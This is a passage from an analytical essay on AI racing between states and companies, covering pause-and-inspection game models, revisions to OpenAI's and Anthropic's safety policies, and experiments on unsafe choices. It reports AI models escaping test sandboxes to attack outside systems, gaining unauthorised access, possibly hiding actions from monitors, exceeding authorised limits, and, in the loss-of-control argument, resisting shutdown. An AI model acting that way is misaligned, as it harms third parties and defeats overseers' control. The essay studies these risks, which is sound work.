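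The most disputed route is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be helpless later. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

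Their argument about loss of control has more steps:

- Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely.
- Developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend. Training rewards what a system does and reveals little about why it does it, so a system may behave well in tests and differently in use.
- Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to seek them and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.
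- A race leaves less time for research on these problems and makes the rivals more secretive.
- No authority can impose safety rules on rival states, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

The steps about AI's goals are the most uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey from the same year, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

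Nearly all of this argument would also apply to a race between companies. Companies face the same trade-off between speed and safety, and a system with the wrong goals is just as dangerous if commercial rivalry caused the rush to build it. Only the lack of an authority that can restrain the competitors is specific to states. The argument is therefore a good reason to fear a race between states, but a weak reason to fear it more than a commercial race that no government restrains.

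States have a strong common interest in preventing any of them from losing control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give its rivals methods for keeping control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Would a decisive lead make the world safer?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the risk of losing control. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead. As Rendall and colleagues present his case, a country with only a narrow lead has to keep racing, whereas "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country with a healthy lead could use some of that lead for extra safety work when AI began to improve itself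 rapidly, then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a related case for a lead held by a coalition of democracies.

Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on several things going right. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking first. America would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without intolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They add that an American monopoly might help a dictator at home.

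Individual American developers hold the lead over China, and they are much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors. A developer that used six months of that lead for safety work could fall behind other American companies in the first month. The United States could use its lead this way only by slowing all its companies together, so Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a domestic rule that applies to all of them.

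James Fearon questions whether the lead would be decisive. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to find and destroy its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues discuss, Fearon argues that the defender could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even a brilliant weapon design must also go through procurement and production before it changes the balance of power, which gives a rival time to respond.

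If Fearon is right, the loser of the AI race keeps its nuclear deterrent, so winning is worth much less. This weakens the case for taking great risks to win. It also weakens the motive for preventive war, but only if governments believe the loser's deterrent would survive. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a state that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

Fearon also asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that is supposed to be beyond what people can conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could find the submarines. Neither side has evidence to settle the question, so a government deciding whether to race would have to guess.

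### Does it help to know how strong the rival is?

A government must also guess how far its rival has got. After the Second World War, Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In Armstrong's model, however, better information usually made the race more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain when each can happen. They adapted Armstrong's model to two states and added luck, so the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. The higher the "decisiveness" of the race, the more likely that state is to win. A state half a point ahead wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 95 percent if it is 6.

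More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a state that cuts corners can be more confident of gaining from it. The early history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew what extra effort would achieve, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. The project went ahead with its first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

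Learning about a rival's capabilities can make states more or less careful. If they discover they are far apart, they are under less pressure to race, because the leader is safe and the laggard has little hope of winning. If they discover they are close, they cut their precautions to get ahead. In an example with high enmity (0.9), the calming effect is stronger when decisiveness is below 6, so public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy, while the reverse is true above 6. Armstrong's model is the extreme case of decisiveness, in which the higher score always wins, and this helps to explain its bleak result about openness.

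Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with two Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He offered no proof, but the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. In the space race, by contrast, both sides could see that they were close. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and the United States sped up its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later.

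The missile case supports the theory less than it first appears to. The United States learned in 1961 that it was not behind, yet it went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of being behind cannot explain that increase, so better information would not necessarily have stopped the build-up.

In the basic model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness contribute too, both states took fewer precautions, because each received a smaller share of the benefit from its own care. This version fits AI better, since a country in second place can also train and use a dangerous system.

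Applying the model to the United States and China requires a value for decisiveness, and nobody has measured one. Public tests show that the two countries' models are months apart. Knowing this would encourage both to hurry if a small lead almost guaranteed victory, but openness should help if luck and later adoption matter more. The states in the model, like Armstrong's teams, choose their precautions only once, so the model cannot show how information would help them police an agreement to pause.

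### How long could two countries keep a pause?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) addresses an objection that Amodei and others have raised, that a government that restrains its own industry may lose its lead to a foreign programme. The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Each goes through the same takeoff period as the companies in Gan's model of competing labs.

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six because much of the follower's progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Suppose the follower's own research adds a to its capability each month, and copying closes a fraction δ of the gap, G. With constant research speed, the follower catches a halted leader after

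ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

If copying initially supplies about four times as much progress as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lag. In the full model, where research accelerates, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. But the 12 months are an assumption. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much copying they would require.

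A leader that pauses alone must restart within a year or lose its lead. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but each could gain by secretly continuing. Gan gives the two countries these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

The numbers combine the value of surviving (1), the value of controlling the technology (4) and the cost of development. The countries share the value of control unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A mutual pause therefore gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

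This is another prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries can escape it by paying for inspections. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, its rival restarts and both get 1. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2. Inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time to make cheating unprofitable, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is roughly what the country would get by complying.

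The countries need to detect a violation of the pause before the follower catches up. If catching up takes only a few months, they must pay for more intensive inspections to keep the same chance of detection. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is how much better a mutual pause is for each country than a race. At the inspection cost Gan assumes, 1.5 is enough only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up.

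During the pause, that time shrinks:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up | Payoff from the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

A secret programme catches up faster if it starts later in the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Compute again doubles every six months, so a programme that starts in month 24 has 16 times as much as one that starts on the first day. Returns to compute diminish, so its own research runs only four times as fast. That would cut the catch-up time by three-quarters if copying sped up equally, but copying doesn't speed up, so the time falls by about half. The leader's visible advantage is the same size as before, but it now leaves less time to respond.

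At month 18.9 the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. Sufficient inspections would then leave each country with a payoff below the 1 it would get from racing, so the agreement fails. If inspections cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.4 months is enough, and the agreement holds at least until month 31.8, when Gan's calculation stops applying. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so by then a cheating follower could no longer catch up before the leader was due to restart. If inspections cost twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

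Several other changes move the date:

- If compute doubles every three months, the agreement fails at month 10.9.
- If the leader needs two months to restart, it also fails at month 10.9.
- If the follower must match the leader's safety research and inspectors can confirm it, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months and there is no agreement at the original cost.

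China's position may be less favourable to an agreement than the follower's in Gan's main case. There, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. ChinaTalk estimates that leading American developers have 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which would make China's figure about 6 percent if both use the same share for research. In Gan's alternative case closest to that figure, the follower catches up in 9.1 months and the agreement fails at month 8.

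The dates are not forecasts, because Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the game's risks are much milder than those in the takeoff model. When Gan used the takeoff model's figures, a race carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader preferred letting a cheat get ahead to joining such a race, so its threat to restart was not credible at first. An agreement was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a version with a 25 percent risk at full speed, it lasted about three days. Gan also had to assume that a competitor that passes the halted leader wins decisively, although in the simulation a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish the takeoff first. The more dependable result is that a pause becomes harder to police if chips keep accumulating, which suggests that an agreement should also limit chips or make inspections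 stricter over time.

### When slowing only the leader's companies raises the risk

A government that cannot get an agreement might still slow its own companies. Gan calculated the global probability of catastrophe under several such policies, assuming the follower races at full speed. The result depends on whether the first country to complete the takeoff has an AI that can end the danger everywhere, or whether the other country continues and creates danger of its own.

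| What the leader does | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger (%) | Global risk if both countries continue to the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80 | 99 |
| Slows down to keep monthly risk under a ceiling | 97 | 99 |
| Uses only older AI models for its research | 87 | 97 |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29 | 94 |
| Puts 5 percent of compute into capability and 25 percent into safety | 41 | 86 |

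The risk ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe, ignoring the follower, from 75 to 65 percent. But it slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous, so the follower can catch up. For a time the world then has two highly dangerous programmes instead of one, and the follower's safety knowledge grows at only half the leader's normal rate. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Restricting research to older models delays the leader at the same late stage, with a similar but smaller effect.

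The pause and the low research share work better because they don't concentrate the delay at the most dangerous stage. The pause is also a numerical version of Aschenbrenner's plan, since the leader uses its entire lead for safety. This lowers the risk from 80 to 29 percent. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 percent, but a mutual pause can continue for longer. After 24 months it brings the risk down to 7 percent, whereas a leader that paused alone would have lost its lead at month 12.

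In the second column of figures, where the follower carries on to the end, a lead helps much less, and even the 12-month pause leaves a 94 percent risk. The ceiling and the restriction to older models no longer increase the total, which is already close to certainty. So the claim that slowing American companies alone would make the world more dangerous is true in this model only for some policies, and only if the winner can make everyone safe. The model doesn't show how a slowdown would affect actual Chinese developers, because Gan's follower races on regardless.

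### Two models that leave out each other's race

Gan's two models use the same takeoff period and the same assumed 75 percent risk, so their results can be compared. Without a foreign rival, a common rule that nearly halted capability research cut the risk to 6 percent. With a foreign rival following behind, a leader that slowed its research that much would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. If the leader must stay ahead and keeps its safety spending unchanged, the best constant research share is 2.5 percent, and the global risk falls only from 80 to 57 percent. The follower accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. On these assumptions, a foreign rival removes much of the benefit a domestic rule would otherwise have.

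This comparison shows how far a foreign rival limits the remedy for commercial racing, but not how much either rivalry contributes to the racing speed. Gan fitted the contest between labs to an assumed racing speed and included no foreign rival in that model, so any haste that real companies owe to fear of China or to government pressure would count as competition for the commercial prize.

The two-country model has the opposite gap because it treats each country as a single actor. It sets the leader's full speed at a 50 percent research share, the same share that the other model attributes to three companies racing one another. Commercial competition is therefore already built into the national race, but the calculation does not separate the two. The model also omits competition among Chinese developers. Measuring which rivalry matters more would require a model with several companies in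 each country, each free to respond to its domestic competitors, its foreign competitors and its own government. Gan acknowledges that the two-country model does not solve for companies and governments together.

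## What have AI companies done under competitive pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened written safety commitments and given their competitors' behaviour as a reason. In 2026, both also slowed some of their work while their rivals carried on. These decisions are better evidence of how competition affects companies than Gan's models, which start from an assumed racing speed and so cannot show that rivalry makes real companies less careful.

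### How long does a lead last?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and became the first of 17 models to take a turn at the top by June 2026. Epoch AI found that the median lead since GPT-4 lasted about seven weeks. These were the longest:

| Model | Developer | Days in the lead | Overtaken by |
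|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 352 | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus |
| o1 | OpenAI | 98 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 96 | OpenAI's o1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 84 | OpenAI's o1-mini |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 61 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 58 | OpenAI's GPT-5 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times". Epoch counts each new leading model, even when the same company made the previous one, and half the leads in the table ended when OpenAI released a better model than its own. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's models led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for the 23 days between Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December. A company can stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks, but only if it keeps releasing better models.

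The margins between leading models are small. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch scored it at 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, ProPakistani reported. Epoch recalculates its scores as it adds tests and models, and its later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Each model's uncertainty range is about 158 to 170, so the scores don't show which is better. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would have lasted longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

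Epoch's scores through the first half of 2026 show only American leaders, so every new top score came from the existing leader or another American company. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, however, lists Google DeepMind's models as both American and British. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in the first half of 2026, reached 153.2 in May, slightly below what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. Other rankings can differ. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the claim that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times.

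Of the 17 models, only o1 and o1-mini led for more than three months, so a developer that spent an extra three months testing a finished model would usually release it after a better one had appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and five further versions, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, in the eight and a half months to April 2026.

OpenAI also has financial reasons to keep up that pace. According to a report by The Information, summarised in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the company will burn another $40 billion in 2027 and expects its revenue to triple that year, to $105 billion. With those plans, it can hardly afford to keep its best product in testing for a quarter of the year.

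None of this proves that any company became less cautious. The Decoder points out that the jumps between leading models have become smaller as well as more frequent, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation. To find out whether any company did, we have to look at their tests and safety policies.

### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

The most direct evidence would be a company that tested less because a competitor was close. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. This is consistent with a race to the bottom, but the reviews could be shorter for other reasons. OpenAI had begun to rely more on automated tests, supplemented by slower expert investigations. It also exempts most models derived from a model already judged to be below its danger thresholds, unless it has reason to think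 their abilities have grown significantly. A record of how long each model spent in testing, compared with its rivals' launch dates, would be much more convincing than the reports alone.

The same month brought firmer evidence, in writing. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards a model with those abilities needs. "We may adjust our requirements", OpenAI announced, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and meets three conditions:

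- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another developer would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents fewer attacks. That is true, but it also means the first condition becomes easier to satisfy as the world becomes more dangerous, because each additional unguarded model makes less difference. If every developer had this clause, one careless release could lead all the others to weaken their protections. The third condition would keep those protections stronger than the careless developer's, but possibly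 only slightly. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out the provision.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Before a release, an internal group judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when this changes the group's decision. Outsiders would therefore notice if OpenAI formally lowered its requirements, but might not notice if it applied the existing ones more leniently because a competitor had been careless.

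The clause applies to any frontier developer, American or Chinese. Chinese open-weight models may be the most likely trigger, because anyone who downloads a model's parameters can remove its safeguards, and Chinese developers tend to match American capabilities within months. If a Chinese release did trigger the clause, it would lower safety standards at an American company without either government acting. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but its announcements about its 2026 pauses do not indicate that it has used the clause.

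Not every change OpenAI made should be blamed on competition. In the same revision, it stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The company's explanation, which one can doubt, did not involve a rival. It said such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with them through its rules on how people use its products.

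### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to have a matching set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

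In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped an earlier promise. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix contains narrower promises. The two that involve delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

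- **Anthropic is ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **All the competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
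- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if doing so costs no more than it cost the competitor, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic makes no promise for the case in which a careless competitor is close, which is when racing is most tempting in the formal models. It would also find it hard to claim a significant lead when its best model and OpenAI's were 0.3 points apart on Epoch's index. The second promise could matter more. Caution would depend on trust, as in the two-player game, but Anthropic would have to trust every competitor at once, including any Chinese developer that reached the same level.

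Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that there was no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

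Anthropic's claim that a pause by one company could make the world less safe deserves some suspicion, because it is also convenient for Anthropic. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowered the total risk. But the labs in that model are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument assumes that the lab that pauses is safer than the ones that continue, so that a pause would leave only the more dangerous labs competing. The model therefore cannot settle whether Anthropic is right, and Anthropic has not given figures of its own.

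Competition is not the only explanation Anthropic gave. In a post accompanying the policy, Anthropic (2026) described three difficulties:

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic therefore could not make a strong public case for joint action.

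Governments had also been slow to act, and politicians cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. The last difficulty was technical. The research organisation RAND considers the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model "currently not possible", and thinks a developer would probably need help from the national security community to achieve it.

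Anthropic would have faced that last obstacle even without competitors. Having promised to stop until it could keep out the best state hackers, it would still have had to choose between a very long pause and a new promise. Competition changed how much Anthropic stood to lose by stopping. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of a race to the bottom, not in response to any particular launch.

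Anthropic's documents refer to "competitors" and "other AI developers" without naming a country. Its policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, and it treats attackers backed by "top-tier states" as a threat to the security of Anthropic's models. The policy therefore presents foreign rivals mainly as groups that might steal its models, while the argument about losing its competitive position applies to any developer with a frontier model.

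The revised policy also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers, and publish safety goals and grade itself against them. These requirements make it easier to see what the company is doing, but none requires it to stop. Four revisions later, the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

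The history of Anthropic's safety policy also contains some evidence against the race to the bottom. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's precautions. Within a few months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own, with what it considers a reasonable burden, and some other developers have since introduced similar filters. Rivals seem willing to match one another's precautions when doing so doesn't affect their release schedules.

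### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work on a prototype after a security incident, which suggests that AI companies don't always hurry regardless of the danger. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that the test environment used to fetch code packages, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved and barred its researchers from using it.

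OpenAI described its wider response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first stopped its frontier models from running in any research job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of the framework's two danger levels. It paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI later said it restarted that run on 28 August, and AFP reported that Astra's release began on 3 September.

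OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it acknowledged that the precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation of the hack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is tiny compared with a projected cash burn of $45 billion, so the lost time and the permanent monitoring matter more.

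A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, disclosed in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

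On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release is better evidence of restraint than pausing training, because a finished model could have earned money at once.

Other companies also paused or delayed work. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

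Rival companies kept releasing and announcing models around the time of the pauses. Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest training run was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it announced its own pauses, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident behind OpenAI's second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Among Chinese developers, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek released a test model on 21 August.

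OpenAI slowed down within weeks of one of the strongest Chinese releases to date, when its American competitors were at most months behind. This shows that neither Chinese nor American competition rules out every pause.

The pauses fit a more careful version of the theory quite well. By Gan's three-lab figures, a lab that gave up two weeks would lose around 1.4 percent of its expected payoff. A company might well accept that loss to stop its own software from attacking other businesses. Much of the danger from such agents falls on the developer, which could lose customers, face lawsuits and attract new regulation if the attacks continued. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of these pauses shows whether a company would wait in the harder case, where most of the harm would fall on others and nobody could yet see it.

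Technical problems alone explain a good deal, since a model that exploits its test environment is a defective product as well as a security problem. Law may also have contributed. California and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and a company that ignores its published framework can be embarrassed, or worse, because regulators can read it. OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own post named the attack and Astra's abilities as the two developments that had made the work urgent, and did not mention a rival.

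OpenAI's two training pauses were also short, both lasting less than half the seven weeks that a typical model spends at the top of Epoch's index. OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it soon had newer models to offer, including Sol 6.2 by 2 December.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would need cooperation from its competitors, and the third from governments, including China's.

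Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed to the Muse delay as an example of what a company could do on its own. Employees of AI companies gave their views in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Most employees cannot set a release date, so the letter is evidence of opinion inside the companies but only weak evidence of what the companies will do.

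Amodei and Altman each made unilateral promises only about things that would not slow their companies down. A company can let evaluators see how it works without delaying a launch, but it would lose market share if it limited its pace and rivals did not. The promises are equally consistent with sincerely wanting a common rule and with wanting credit, so an action that put their companies at a disadvantage would be better evidence of sincerity.

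In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of writing. The measure, called perplexity, is lower when predictions are better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but that shared safety measures were more urgent, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Altman hoped the field could agree on common limits, and linked the idea to the standards companies had promised to develop under the White House Accord.

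Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that this openness makes the race safer if companies can use the information to punish a rival for speeding up, but companies have not yet agreed on a maximum pace to enforce.

Rival companies also continued to do business with each other. In August OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor after Musk's company SpaceX bought it, saying it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The tool, renamed Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's Astra models under stronger rules on how SpaceX may use them and their outputs. The companies reached this deal even though Musk had sued OpenAI and lost, and his own models compete directly with OpenAI's. This suggests that they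 are less hostile in business than their public quarrel implies.

A limit based on perplexity would have a serious gap because the measure covers only pretraining. Figures are also hard to compare across developers, who divide text into units differently and train on different data. Under such a limit, a company could still make the kind of progress OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's published graph shows little difference in pretraining between the two models, yet Epoch's index rose from about 126 to 152. According to thezvi, nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training and from having models reason step by step before they answer.

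## What do experiments and expert surveys show about racing?

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company shortened its safety tests because of a rival, its investors or a change in its product. In an experiment, researchers can give every player the same rules and record each choice. Two studies from 2026 did this with a simplified AI race, one using people and the other using language models. Role-playing exercises and an expert survey cover governments, which both experiments left out.

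### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In every round, the two players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The players also earned points, worth 2 pence each. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points (£2), or they split the prize if they were level.

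The winner could lose everything through a "setback". The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who tied each faced their own risk. A player who lost the race faced no setback risk and kept the points from the rounds.

Suppose A and B are level after five rounds, with two Unsafe choices and 7 points each, and the sixth round turns out to be the last. If A chooses Unsafe and B chooses Safe, A earns 2.4 points, finishes half a step ahead and wins the prize, for a total of 109.4. A has now chosen Unsafe in three of six rounds, so in the 60 percent group it has a 30 percent chance of losing it all. Its expected payoff is 0.7 × 109.4, or 76.6 points. The same calculation gives A's other payoffs:

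| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 46.4 | 7.6 |
| **A chooses Unsafe** | 76.6 | 41.3 |

A does better by choosing Unsafe, whatever B chooses. This is also true in the 90 percent group, because a difference of half a step decides who gets the prize.

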